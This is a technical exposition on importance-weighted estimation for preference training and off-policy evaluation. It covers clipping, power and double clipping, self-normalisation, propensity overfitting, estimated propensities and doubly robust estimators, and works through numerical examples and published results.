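With ε = 0.2, PPO's clipping removes the gradient from a token with a positive advantage once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and from a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 0.8. This limits how far the policy moves on old data. Tokens that have moved the wrong way keep their gradient, so clipping doesn't limit the weights in general. For example, a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 50 still has its gradient multiplied by 50.

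*Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) replaces this switch with a bounded penalty for moving away from a reference policy. A token's gradient stays active even when its penalty reaches the bound. The method was more accurate than a PPO-style baseline in all seven matched comparisons on mathematics problems with older answers, by up to 2.58 percentage points. An automatic checker scored the answers, so the result may not carry over to human comparisons.

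Clipping the length of the batch gradient shrinks every comparison's contribution by the same factor, so one heavily weighted comparison can still determine most of the direction. Suppose 32 comparisons have gradients of length 1 in perpendicular directions, and one of them gets a weight of 100. After the total gradient is scaled back to length 1, each of the other 31 contributes a step of about 0.01, compared with about 0.18 if the heavy comparison were absent.

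### Clipping in preference training

Nguyen and colleagues' weighted version of DPO, called IS-DAAs (importance-sampling direct alignment algorithms), caps the product of both answers' importance ratios. DPO's loss implicitly penalizes leaving the reference policy, but this penalty works properly only on answers that the current policy would write. The ratios reweight the old answers to represent those. The printed formula takes the larger of the product and the threshold, which would set a floor, but the text clearly describes a cap.

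In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model in place of human judges. When the penalty was weak (β = 0.01), DPO and most of the alternatives peaked after 30–40% of the training data and then got worse, while the weighted version kept improving or stayed level. The best cap tested had a logarithm of 1.0, which makes the cap about 2.7 if the logs are natural. With that cap, the model's summaries won about 92% of comparisons with the preferred summaries in the data.

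In a test on Anthropic's dialogue data with three training runs per method, GPT-4 preferred the weighted model's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rates were 6.3% for the weighted model, 5.8% for DPO, and 6.9% for χ-PO, a competing method.

The cap probably isn't the main reason for these gains. During training, the average importance ratio fell, so more and more comparisons had weights near zero, where a cap has no effect, and the policy stopped changing. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping. The weights also shrink for preferred answers that have become unlikely, which is the drawback described earlier for weighted gradients.

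Clipping has a similar role in diffusion models, which produce an image or video by removing noise in many steps. Diffusion-DPO applies the DPO loss at a randomly chosen step. *SIPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that this training was unstable and traced part of the instability to steps with low importance weights. In its image model, weights below 0.9 occurred only in steps 0 to 63 out of 1,000, where the image has little noise left.

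DPO-C&M, the simpler of the two remedies tested, masks the unreliable steps and clips the weight to a narrow range around 1. SIPO also multiplies the score gap inside the logistic function by the inverse of the ratio, clipped to the same kind of range. It computes this clipped inverse for both items in a pair and uses the larger value. The inverse appears because the method puts the weight into the target policy's formula and then solves for the reward. SIPO's factor therefore doesn't reweight the sample in the usual way, so the guarantee that importance weighting is unbiased doesn't apply.

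The table gives total scores on VBench, a benchmark for generated video, for a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 human comparisons.

| Method | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 80.91 | 80.91 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 81.16 | 67.28 |
| DPO-C&M | 81.37 | 81.46 |
| SIPO | 81.53 | 81.68 |

Clipping and masking together prevented the collapse, and SIPO's reweighting added about 0.2 points. The results have no error margins. The methods also used different values of β (2 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.02 for SIPO), although each value suited its method. In a human evaluation on 200 prompts, SIPO's videos ranked first 67% of the time.

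The effect of the weights is clearer in another experiment, in which Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model, on 700,000 images from stronger models. It could hardly have produced most of these images itself. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO made the model worse. Importance weights prevented the decline but gave no clear improvement. This fits the early-stopping explanation, because weights can keep a model from learning the wrong thing from unsuitable data without making the data more useful.

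Clipping can also make sense when there are no old answers to correct for. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, don't assume the Bradley–Terry model. They treat preference learning as a game in which two policies each propose an answer, and look for a policy that no other policy beats on average, after a penalty for leaving the reference policy. At each step, the current policy writes answers y and y′, and a label Z records whether y won. The advantage is

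A = ½ − Z + β [ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − ln(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))],

and the gradient is the clipped advantage times ∇ln π(y) − ∇ln π(y′). The algorithm moves against this gradient, so a win makes y more likely.

The label only adds or subtracts ½, so extreme advantages come from the penalty. With β = 0.1 and a cap of 1, clipping starts when the bracketed difference reaches 5 in magnitude if it has the same sign as the label term, and 15 if it has the opposite sign. Clipping therefore weakens the pull back towards the reference policy when the policy has moved far from it.

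We can bound the resulting bias in the simplest case, a softmax policy with one adjustable parameter per answer and no prompts. The difference between the two gradients then has length √2 whenever the answers differ, so the bias is at most

√2 · E[max(|A| − M, 0)].

The algorithm samples answers from the current policy, so it rarely draws answers that have become very unlikely. An answer's log-ratio can be large and positive only if the reference policy gave that answer a tiny probability. The cap needed for a given bias therefore depends on the reference policy.

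The convergence proof by Tiapkin and colleagues assumes that the gradient's bias stays below a tolerance and that its noise variance is proportional to M² divided by the batch size, where M is the cap. Doubling the cap therefore requires four times as many comparisons per batch to keep the variance the same. The proof also includes an error term for accumulated bias, so training longer with a fixed cap may not bring the policy all the way to the solution. The paper reports competitive results for a practical version on language models, but these don't isolate the effect of clipping.

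### Softer ways to shrink a weight

A hard cap gives weights of 6 and 6,000 the same value. Raising the weight to a power between 0 and 1 shrinks large weights while keeping their order, and leaves no flat region where gradients vanish. For the four pairs, taking the square root of p/q reduces the weight of pair 4 from 5 to 2.24. It also raises the weight of pair 1 from 0.50 to 0.71, which partly offsets the reduction. The expected estimate is 0.630, and the variance is 0.34 per comparison.

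Aouali studies this and a related form called exponential smoothing, which applies the power only to the logging probability:

π/π₀^α, with α between 0 and 1.

Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary importance ratio. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the size of the bias is at most the average of 1 − π₀^(1−α) over answers from the target policy. The variance is at most the average of π/π₀^(2α−1) over the same answers, divided by n. Lowering α therefore reduces the bound on the variance but raises the bound on the bias. Aouali also chooses α from the data by minimising the sum of a bias term and a noise term from a theoretical error bound.

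Exponential smoothing was designed for problems in which a system picks one of many actions and is less suitable for whole answers from a language model. If the tokens in a 500-token answer have an average log-probability of −1 under π₀, the whole answer has probability e^(−500). Even α = 0.99 then multiplies the importance ratio by e^(−5), or about 0.007, which removes nearly all of the estimate. Raising the whole ratio to a power avoids this problem because the two tiny probabilities largely cancel first.

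Double clipping also raises small weights, but with a floor:

max(min(w, U), 1/L), with U and L both at least 1.

Lichtenberg and colleagues show that the floor adds an upward bias, which offsets some of the downward bias from the cap. With U = L = 1.25, the floor raises pair 1's weight from 0.50 to 0.80. The expected estimate rises from 0.509 with the cap alone to 0.584, while the variance hardly changes. As U and L approach 1, all weights approach 1 and the estimate approaches the plain average.

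They set U equal to L and tested the method in 100 simulations, each with eight actions and 300 rounds. Double clipping had a lower mean squared error than clipping alone. They don't give a rule for choosing U and L, and the offset depends on the unknown outcomes. In our example, double clipping gives too much weight to the evenly matched pair 1, which makes up for giving too little to pair 4. If model A rarely won on pair 1, the same floor would correct much less of the bias.

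The table compares these methods with the uncapped estimate and the plain average. The last three columns give the root mean squared error for different numbers of comparisons.

| Weights | Expected estimate | Variance per comparison | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p/q | 0.738 | 1.19 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Cap of 1.25 | 0.509 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Cap of 1.25, floor of 0.80 | 0.584 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
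| Square root of p/q | 0.630 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| All weights 1 (plain average) | 0.628 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

With 10 comparisons, all the modified weights do better than p/q, but the plain average does better still. By 1,000 comparisons, p/q is clearly best. A biased method should therefore be used only if it beats both the plain average and the noisy unbiased estimate.

### Weights normalised by length

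Another way to limit the weight of a long answer is to average over its tokens. The length-normalised ratio of an answer with T tokens is w^(1/T), so it is also a power of the ratio, with an exponent that shrinks as the answer gets longer. In the earlier example of 500-token answers, the whole-answer ratios had a second moment of about 145. If their logarithms are normally distributed, nearly all the length-normalised ratios are within about 2% of 1, so normalising removes almost all of the variance but also almost all of the correction.

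Weighted preference optimization (WPO), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a similar average. It weights each pair in the DPO loss by the current policy's length-normalised probabilities for the two answers. It doesn't divide by the logging policy's probabilities, so it works when those are unknown. The weights favour answers whose tokens are likely under the current policy, but they aren't importance ratios and don't give an unbiased estimate of the loss on new answers.

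*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compared WPO with DPO on a 300-million-parameter speech model. The preferred examples were recordings of people, and the rejected ones were the model's own speech. The table shows the word error rate on LibriTTS, a set of read English speech. Before preference training, the model's rate was 3.9%.

| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
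|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.6% | 29.8% |
| WPO | 4.8% | 25.6% |

WPO gave little protection when β was small, whereas the product of whole-answer ratios in IS-DAAs prevented a decline at the same β. The tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison, but WPO's length normalisation may explain part of the difference. If each token in a 500-token answer loses 0.05 in log-probability, the whole-answer ratio falls to e^(−25), which effectively removes the comparison from training, while the length-normalised weight falls by only 5%. In the WPO run with β = 0.01, the average log-probability of the original model's speech fell by 8.4 per token, so the weights would have become small only after the model had changed a great deal.

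Vu and colleagues also propose their own weight. They divide the length-normalised probability of a training example by that of the model's own output, cap the ratio s at 1, and use 4s(1 − s) as the weight. The weight is largest at s = ½ and zero at s = 0 and s = 1, so an example that is at least as likely as the model's own output has no influence on training.

### Are clipped pairs too rare to matter?

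A common defence of clipping is that it affects only a few observations. *Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019) expects truncation to become extremely rare near the end of training, so the gradients have very little bias. This is plausible in its setting because the method trains the distribution it samples from, and the weights even out as that distribution approaches the target. With a fixed set of human comparisons, the logging policy stays the same and training moves the target policy away from it, so the weights usually become more uneven.

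It also matters how we count. The bias depends on how common the clipped answers are under the target policy, and they are always more common there than in the data. Each clipped answer has a ratio above U, so

share under the target policy ≥ U × share in the logged data.

If a cap of 20 affects 1% of the logged answers, it affects at least 20% of the answers that the target policy would write. The gap can be larger. For the 500-token answers, again assuming normally distributed log-ratios, a cap of 10 affects 1.6% of the logged answers and 53% of the target policy's answers.

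Aouali gives an example in which clipping defeats the purpose of training. A system chooses among 100 actions. Action 1 succeeds 10% of the time, and each later action succeeds slightly less often. In 95% of rounds, the logging policy picks action 50, which succeeds only 5.1% of the time. It splits the other 5% evenly among the remaining actions. There are 50,000 rounds, and the weights are capped at 100.

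A policy that always picks action 1 has an importance ratio of 1,980 whenever that action appears. Clipping lowers the policy's expected estimate from 0.10 to about 0.005. The estimate for action 50 stays at 0.051, so a learner that picks the action with the highest clipped estimate will choose action 50, the action the logging policy picks most often. The cap changes at most 5% of the records, but those are the only records of any other action. Removing the cap only partly solves the problem, because each rare action appears only about 25 times. The unclipped estimate for action 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the highest of 99 such estimates may well belong to a poor action.

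An analyst can bound the bias from a cap without knowing any preference probabilities. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the bias can't exceed the missing weight, which is 1 minus the average clipped weight. In the four-pair example with the cap of 1.25, the missing weight is 0.25, so apart from sampling error the true average preference must lie between 0.509 and 0.759. For the 500-token answers with a cap of 10, the missing weight is 0.37, and a range that wide would often leave it unclear which of two policies people prefer.

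## Self-normalisation and estimated propensities

In the long run the propensity weights average 1, but in a single sample their average can be well above or below 1, and the estimate is then usually off in the same direction. Self-normalisation corrects for this by dividing the weighted sum of the labels by the sum of the weights:

V̂_SN = Σ wZ / Σ w.

Survey statisticians call this the Hájek estimator, after Jaroslav Hájek. In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015), Swaminathan and Joachims recommended it for training policies on logged data and traced the idea to a 1956 paper by Hale Trotter and John Tukey.

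Suppose 100 rounds of the four-pair example turn out like this:

| Pair | Draws | Wins for model A | Weight p/q | Total weight | Weighted wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 24 | 0.50 | 24 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 | 0.83 | 25 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 1.67 | 25 | 20 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 5.00 | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | | 109 | 84.5 |

Pair 4 came up seven times instead of the expected five. The unnormalised estimate is 84.5/100 = 0.845, and the self-normalised one is 84.5/109 = 0.775, much closer to the true 0.7375.

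The two unnormalised win rates also don't sum to 1. Model B's weighted wins add up to 24.5, so its estimated win rate is 0.245, which brings the total to 1.09. More generally, adding a constant c to every outcome should raise the estimate by c, but it raises the unnormalised estimate by c times the average weight. The self-normalised estimate rises by exactly c. It also stays between 0 and 1 because it is a weighted average of zeros and ones.

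Self-normalisation also replaces some of the weight lost to clipping. With the cap of 1.25 from the previous section, it raises the long-run estimate from 0.509 to 0.679.

For the total preference, where each comparison counts in both orders, the self-normalised estimate is

Σ w(winner) / Σ [w(winner) + w(loser)],

the share of all the weight that belongs to winning answers.

### Bias and variance

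Let X̄ be the average of wZ and W̄ the average weight. The error of the self-normalised estimate is

V̂_SN − V = (X̄ − V·W̄)/W̄.

The numerator is the average of w(Z − V), which has mean zero, and the denominator approaches 1 as the sample grows. The large-sample variance is therefore

n · Var ≈ E[w²(Z − V)²].

For the four pairs this variance is 0.27, down from 1.19. Subtracting the true value, 0.7375, from every label before weighting and adding it back at the end would give the same variance. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that the mean squared errors of these two methods differ only by a term of order 1/n². An analyst can't subtract the true value, since it is the unknown target, but self-normalisation has nearly the same effect without requiring it.

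The variance falls so much because a win on pair 4 used to contribute 5 to the sum, and now it contributes 5 times its distance from the average, which is 5 × 0.2625, or about 1.3.

The price is a small bias. For W̄ near 1, 1/W̄ is roughly 1 − (W̄ − 1), and substituting this into the error gives

bias ≈ −E[w²(Z − V)]/n,

or −0.254/n in the example. It is negative because the heavily weighted pair is one that model A nearly always wins. When pair 4 comes up too often, the estimate is too high, but the large denominator shrinks the error. When it comes up too rarely, the estimate is too low, and the small denominator enlarges the error.

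With 100 comparisons, the self-normalised estimate has a bias of about −0.0025 and a standard deviation of about 0.052. Its error is roughly half that of the unnormalised estimate, even when the unnormalised estimate uses the best possible cap.

The bias is larger when the weights are more extreme. In an experiment with rankings of 14 items in *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026), self-normalising a weighted estimate cut its variance from 313.7 to 6.5 but raised its squared bias from 1.0 to 4.0. In a test with 32,000 records, the variance fell only from 0.31 to 0.15 and the squared bias hardly changed. Both the original and self-normalised estimates were biased, partly because they relied on a learned model of how users read rankings.

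### A better constant than the average

The estimator with an arbitrary constant β subtracted is

V̂_β = β + (1/n) Σ w(Z − β).

The estimator is unbiased for any β fixed in advance, because the expected weight is 1. Jeunen and Gupta show that the variance is lowest when β = Cov(w, wZ)/Var(w), which generally differs from V. In the four-pair example, the best β is 0.99, which gives a variance of 0.20 instead of 0.27.

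Estimating β and V from the same data brings back a bias of order 1/n, which can be avoided by estimating them on separate parts of the data. Jeunen and Gupta recommend the estimated constant once there is a modest amount of data and call self-normalisation a stable default for very small samples. The estimate with a subtracted constant can still fall outside 0 to 1. Replacing the constant with a fitted preference model leads to doubly robust estimators.

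### Propensity overfitting

The average weight matters more in training, because a policy can change it. Suppose a developer looks for the policy with the highest unnormalised estimate. Two ways of coding the same preferences then favour opposite policies. If the developer codes wins as 1 and losses as 0, making the winning answers in the data more likely always raises the estimate, even if they won by luck. If the developer codes wins as 0 and losses as −1, the highest possible estimate is 0, and a policy can reach it by writing only answers that nobody has judged.

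Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting. Their example has k prompts and k possible answers, and the logging policy picks answers at random. Each prompt's matching answer has a loss of −2 and every other answer a loss of −1, so no policy can have a true average loss below −2. If no prompt appears twice in the data, a policy that repeats every logged answer gets a weight of k on each record and an estimated loss of −k or lower. With 100 answers, the estimate is −100 or lower, at least 50 times the best possible loss of −2.

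They tested this by training policies to assign labels to documents and other items. The table shows their results on TMC, a dataset with 22 possible labels, averaged over ten runs. The test loss is the average number of wrong labels.

| Training objective | Coding of losses | Average weight | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnormalised | Positive | 0.00 | 17.3 |
| Unnormalised | Negative | 2.80 | 2.15 |
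| Self-normalised | Positive | 0.94 | 2.08 |
| Self-normalised | Negative | 0.94 | 2.07 |

With positive losses, the unnormalised objective produced a policy that avoided the logged choices almost completely and did worse than random guessing. With self-normalisation, the coding of the losses made almost no difference. All four runs also penalised policies whose estimates had high variance. Without that penalty, even the policy trained with the self-normalised objective had a loss of 3.61, slightly worse than the logging policy's 3.44. On the other three datasets, the penalty had little effect.

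*Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) notes that propensity overfitting has been illustrated with an example but not formally defined. It proposes a broader measure, "bandit error", for how much a learner loses by seeing feedback only on the logged choices.

When overlap fails, self-normalisation can also create an incentive to choose answers that are missing from the data. Suppose the logging policy writes answers A and B half the time each and never writes C. People like B 60% of the time and never like C. A policy that writes C 99% of the time and B 1% of the time has a true value of 0.006. Its self-normalised estimate is about 0.60, because the estimate averages only over B, the 1% of the policy's answers that appear in the data. The unnormalised estimate is right on average here only because C's true value is zero. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate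 Policy Learning* (2024) describes the same problem for continuous actions, where training can raise the self-normalised score by moving the policy away from the data and shrinking the denominator.

In such cases the average weight would be about 0.01 instead of 1, which makes the problem detectable. Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, suggest discarding a trained policy if its average weight differs from 1 by more than sampling error allows. In their experiment the acceptable range was 0.974 to 1.026. With 100 rounds of the four-pair example it would be about 0.8 to 1.2, so the sample above, with an average weight of 1.09, would pass. A training run that searches over very many policies is likely to find some whose average weight falls outside the range by chance, and these can have the best unnormalised scores.

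### Why small batches cause trouble

The gradient of the self-normalised estimate is

∇V̂_SN = Σ w(Z − V̂_SN)∇log π / Σ w.

The self-normalised gradient makes winning answers more likely, as the unnormalised gradient does, but it also makes losing answers less likely, because Z − V̂_SN is negative for them. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, write this gradient as a sum of differences in outcome between pairs of records, which shows that a constant added to every outcome cancels.

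Large models train on small batches of data, and the average gradient over batches should equal the gradient on the full dataset. This is impossible for a ratio. Joachims and colleagues prove it by supposing that some rule computes an unbiased gradient from one record at a time. If we replace one record, the average of the rule's outputs changes by an amount that depends only on the old and new records. But the change in the full gradient also depends on all the other records, because they are in the denominator.

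The estimate itself shows how large the bias can be. If we self-normalise each batch of the four-pair data separately and average over infinitely many batches, we get:

| Comparisons per batch | Long-run average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.628 |
| 2 | 0.661 |
| 8 | 0.709 |
| 100 | 0.735 |
| True value | 0.7375 |

In a batch of one, the weight cancels and leaves only the label, so averaging over batches gives the plain average of the labels. Averaging over more batches reduces the noise but not the bias, which depends on batch size.

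Joachims and colleagues get around this by subtracting a constant λ from every loss and training on the unnormalised objective, which works with small batches. They train with several values of λ, compute each policy's self-normalised loss on the full dataset, and keep the best policy. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a network learned from the choices of a logging policy that was wrong 49% of the time. The network's error rate was 13% with 50,000 records and 8.2% with 250,000. With λ = 0, the network was worse than the logging policy.

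The values of λ that worked were surprisingly high, between 0.8 and 1.0. Setting the gradient of the ratio to zero shows that, at an optimum, λ should equal the policy's own self-normalised loss, and the trained networks had average losses of only about 0.1. So the equivalence with self-normalisation probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. A λ near 1 mostly rewards correct choices, whereas a λ near 0.1 mostly punishes wrong ones, which gives the network little information about which of the other nine classes is right.

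### Normalising by dataset, batch or prompt

Dividing by the total weight of the whole dataset estimates the policy's value with a bias of order 1/n. Dividing within each prompt gives every prompt the same influence, but the bias then depends on the number of comparisons per prompt and doesn't shrink as prompts are added. Preference datasets often have one comparison per prompt. Normalising the total preference within a single comparison gives

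w(winner)/[w(winner) + w(loser)] = σ(ln w(winner) − ln w(loser)).

If the logging policy is also the reference policy, normalising each comparison separately gives the probability that DPO assigns to the observed choice when β = 1. The average of these probabilities is a reasonable training score but does not estimate the total preference. Suppose the logging policy writes answer A 20% of the time and B otherwise, the target policy writes A 80% of the time, and 70% of people prefer A to B. The target policy's total preference is 0.62. Normalising over the whole dataset converges to that value, while normalising each comparison separately converges to 0.56.

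Normalising within a prompt is necessary when the target probabilities are known only up to a factor that varies between prompts. Otherwise the unknown factors would determine how much each prompt counts. An analyst who needs to normalise this way should collect many answers per prompt.

None of these choices prevents one very large weight from dominating the estimate. If a batch has 31 comparisons with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 100, the last comparison has 76% of the total weight after normalisation, and the effective sample size is 1.7. The normalised estimate stays between 0 and 1, so it may look more reasonable than an unnormalised one, but it depends mostly on one person's choice.

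### Estimated propensities can beat known ones

In the 100-round sample, the platform planned to show pair 4 in 5% of rounds but actually showed it in 7%. If we replace the known propensity with this observed frequency, each draw of pair 4 counts for less, and the estimate becomes

Σₐ p(a) × (share of a's labels that are wins),

the average of the per-pair win rates. For the sample this is (0.50 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 1.00)/4 = 0.75. The large-sample variance is

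n · Var ≈ Σₐ p(a)² μ(a)(1 − μ(a))/q(a) = 0.20.

Using observed frequencies instead of known propensities corrects for the sample that was actually drawn rather than for the sampling plan. This removes the variance that came from which pairs were drawn (0.98) and leaves only the variance that came from people's choices (0.20).

| Estimator | Estimate for the sample | Variance per comparison |
|---|---|---|
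| Known propensities | 0.845 | 1.19 |
| Known propensities, ½ subtracted | 0.800 | 0.44 |
| Self-normalised | 0.775 | 0.27 |
| Best constant (0.99) subtracted | 0.756 | 0.20 |
| Observed frequencies | 0.750 | 0.20 |

The best constant does almost as well as the observed frequencies only because of the numbers in this example. Subtracting 0.99 happens to make the expected weighted outcomes of the four pairs nearly equal, so it hardly matters which pair is drawn.

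Narita, Yasui and Yata (2019) prove in *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* that, with suitably estimated propensities, the weighted estimate has the lowest large-sample variance of any well-behaved estimator. With the true propensities its variance is usually higher, and self-normalising doesn't eliminate the difference. The result requires overlap and a propensity estimate whose error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). The paper recommends overfitting the propensity model somewhat, because the estimated propensities should match the choices in the data more closely than the true ones do.

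They applied this to 57,619 ad impressions from the Japanese company CyberAgent, whose algorithm chose among four designs. Confidence intervals for click rates were 6–34% narrower with the estimated propensities than with the true ones, depending on the method. The true click rates were unknown, so nobody could check whether the narrower intervals were accurate.

Even for the logging policy's own click rate, the intervals narrowed by up to 30%, which seems too large. Every true importance ratio is 1 in this case, and the estimate is just the average number of clicks. Narrowing an interval by 30% requires cutting the variance by about half. Estimated propensities could do that only if the choice of design explained about half of the variation in clicks, which seems unlikely for advertisements. Overfitted propensities may have made the weights too small, which would also make the estimated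 variance too small.

### When almost every pair is unique

Observed frequencies work if each pair appears many times. Even in the four-pair example, a small sample may contain no labels on pair 4, and averaging the other three pairs then gives 0.67 in expectation.

With free text, nearly every pair of answers appears exactly once. Each observed frequency is then 1/n, whatever the logging policy's probability was, so the frequencies don't show which answers were rare. After self-normalisation, each answer's weight is proportional to its probability under the target policy alone, and short answers get almost all the weight. If tokens have an average log-probability of −1, a 100-token answer gets e⁴⁰⁰ times the weight of a 500-token answer.

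Analysts can estimate propensities for broader categories instead. In the Chatbot Arena data mentioned earlier, each pair of models would have about 174 comparisons if they were evenly spread. That is enough to estimate each pair's propensity from how often it appeared. But these estimates can't correct for one pair getting harder prompts than another. Adding topic or language to the categories corrects for more, but leaves fewer comparisons in each category.

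### Few uses so far in preference training

Self-normalised weights seem to be rare in preference optimization, at least in work from 2025 and 2026. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) uses them in a related task, distillation, where a language model learns from sampled answers rather than human preferences. It rescales the answers' weights to sum to one and treats them as constants when computing the gradient.

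Methods that apply importance weights to comparisons tend to limit the weights rather than self-normalise them, as Yang and colleagues do for diffusion models. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their weighted objective is an unbiased estimate of online DPO, which trains on fresh answers from the current policy. The cap they use in practice makes the estimate biased, as self-normalisation would. It would be useful to compare capped and self-normalised weights on the same human comparisons, varying the batch size to measure the bias.

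## Doubly robust estimates of how often a policy is preferred

In the four-pair example, subtracting a constant from every label before weighting cut the variance from 1.19 to as little as 0.20, but only because one constant happened to suit all four pairs. Using a fitted preference model to subtract a different amount for each pair gives the doubly robust estimator, which James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and colleagues developed in the 1990s for medical studies with missing data.

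### A prediction plus a weighted correction

The direct method fits a preference model and averages its predictions over the target. If μ̂(a) is the predicted preference probability for pair a, the estimate is Σₐ p(a)μ̂(a). It uses no weights, so a rare pair can't dominate it, but it doesn't correct the model's mistakes. A model that predicts 0.6 for every pair gives an estimate of 0.6, which is 0.14 too low no matter how many labels the analyst collects.

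The labels contain information about those mistakes. When the platform draws pair A, the residual Z − μ̂(A) is on average equal to the model's error on that pair. We can weight the residuals to represent the target and add their average to the direct estimate:

V̂_DR = Σₐ p(a) μ̂(a) + (1/n) Σ [p(A)/q(A)] · (Z − μ̂(A)).

If the propensities are right, the second term has an expected value of Σₐ p(a)(μ(a) − μ̂(a)), which is exactly what the direct estimate lacks. The sum is therefore unbiased for any model that the analyst chose without using these labels. Its variance is

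n · Var = Σₐ [p(a)²/q(a)] · [μ(1 − μ) + (μ − μ̂)²] − (Σₐ p(a)(μ − μ̂))².

The term μ(1 − μ) comes from people's unpredictable choices, which no model can remove, and (μ − μ̂)² comes from the model's errors.

| Predictions | Variance per comparison | Standard deviation, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every pair (plain weighting) | 1.19 | 0.109 |
| 0.6 for every pair | 0.36 | 0.060 |
| The true μ for every pair | 0.20 | 0.045 |
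| The true μ for pairs 1–3, 0 for pair 4 | 1.27 | 0.113 |

Predicting 0.6 everywhere removes 70% of the variance, even though it is a poor model. The model in the last row is perfect on 95% of the comparisons but does slightly worse than no model, because its one mistake is on the pair with the largest weight. Fitting a model without weights does little to make it accurate on such pairs.

### The product of two errors

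Now suppose the analyst uses propensities q̂ that may be wrong. The weighted residuals then have an expected value of Σₐ p(a)(q(a)/q̂(a))(μ(a) − μ̂(a)). Adding the direct estimate and subtracting the true value gives

bias = Σₐ p(a) · [q(a)/q̂(a) − 1] · [μ(a) − μ̂(a)].

Each pair's contribution to the bias is the error in its propensity times the error in its prediction, so the bias is zero if at least one of the two is right for every pair. Oosterhuis (2023), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, derives the same kind of formula for rankings and points out that the propensities can be right for some items and the predictions for the rest.

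When the weights and the model are both slightly wrong, the doubly robust estimate has a small bias. Suppose the analyst gives pair 4 a weight of 4 instead of 5, the model predicts 0.85 for it instead of 0.95, and everything else is right. Plain weighting then has a bias of −0.048, the direct method −0.025, and the doubly robust estimate −0.005.

The product of the two errors also makes it safer to use flexible machine-learning models, whose errors tend to shrink slowly as the data grow. If both errors shrink like n^(−1/4), then with 10,000 comparisons each is about 0.1, ignoring constants, and their product is about 0.01, the same order as the sampling noise.

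All this assumes that the model's predictions don't depend on the labels used for the correction. If an analyst fits the model to the same labels, the residuals will be too small. In the extreme case, a large network memorises every label, so all the residuals are zero and the correction disappears. The estimate is then the same as the direct method's with an overfitted model.

Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the comparisons into, say, five parts and computing the residuals in each part with a model fitted to the other four. Averaging over the five parts uses every label for the correction. Comparisons that share a prompt should go into the same part, since otherwise a model could be fitted to some of them and then used to compute residuals for the others.

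### Both orders of each comparison

Xu and colleagues apply this construction to the total preference, the chance that a person prefers an answer from the target policy π to one from the logging policy π₀. Their weighted estimate, described earlier, averages half the importance ratio of each winning answer. For the doubly robust version, each comparison contributes

½ [E μ̂(y, y₁) + E μ̂(y, y₂)] + ½ [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] · [Z − μ̂(y₁, y₂)],

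where μ̂(y, y′) is the predicted chance that y beats y′, and E averages over answers y from the target policy.

To compute the first part, the analyst samples new answers from the target policy and uses the preference model, rather than human judges, to predict how they would do against the two logged answers. Both logged answers came from π₀, so each can serve as the opponent.

The difference of ratios in the second part comes from using each comparison in both orders. In the original order, the residual is Z − μ̂(y₁, y₂) and its weight is the ratio w(y₁). If we swap the answers, the label becomes 1 − Z and the prediction becomes 1 − μ̂(y₁, y₂), so the residual changes sign. Its weight becomes w(y₂). Averaging the two orders gives the original residual multiplied by (w(y₁) − w(y₂))/2.

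The correction is zero if the two ratios are equal, which means the target policy has raised or lowered the probability of both answers by the same factor. A model that overrates the first answer against the second underrates the second against the first by the same amount, so the two errors cancel when the ratios are equal.

In the earlier example, π₀ writes answer A 20% of the time and B otherwise, π writes A 80% of the time, and 70% of people prefer A to B. The total preference for π over π₀ is 0.62.

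| Estimator | Variance per comparison |
|---|---|
| Weighted, both orders, no model | 0.68 |
| Doubly robust, true μ, one order | 0.72 |
| Doubly robust, true μ, both orders | 0.24 |
| Doubly robust, μ̂ = ½, both orders | 0.27 |

Even a perfect model doesn't help here with one order, but with both orders, predicting ½ for every comparison is nearly as good as using a perfect model. Most of the gain comes from comparisons of A with A or B with B, whose labels carry no information. Plain weighting still counts them, and each comparison of A with A adds 2 to the sum. In the doubly robust version with both orders, the ratios for these comparisons cancel.

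The cancellation requires the model's predictions for the two orders to add up to 1. A Bradley–Terry model guarantees this, but an AI judge that favours whichever answer it reads first does not. If the two predictions add up to 1.1 on average, the estimate is 0.05 too high, even with the right ratios and unlimited data. Averaging the judge's predictions over both orders removes this error. Setting μ̂ to zero makes the two predictions add up to 0, so the estimate is too low by ½ and the formula does not turn back into plain weighting, as Xu and colleagues state it does.

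Bhargava and colleagues combine the same construction with their set-based weights. For targets on the log-odds scale, the correction must also include the curvature weight.

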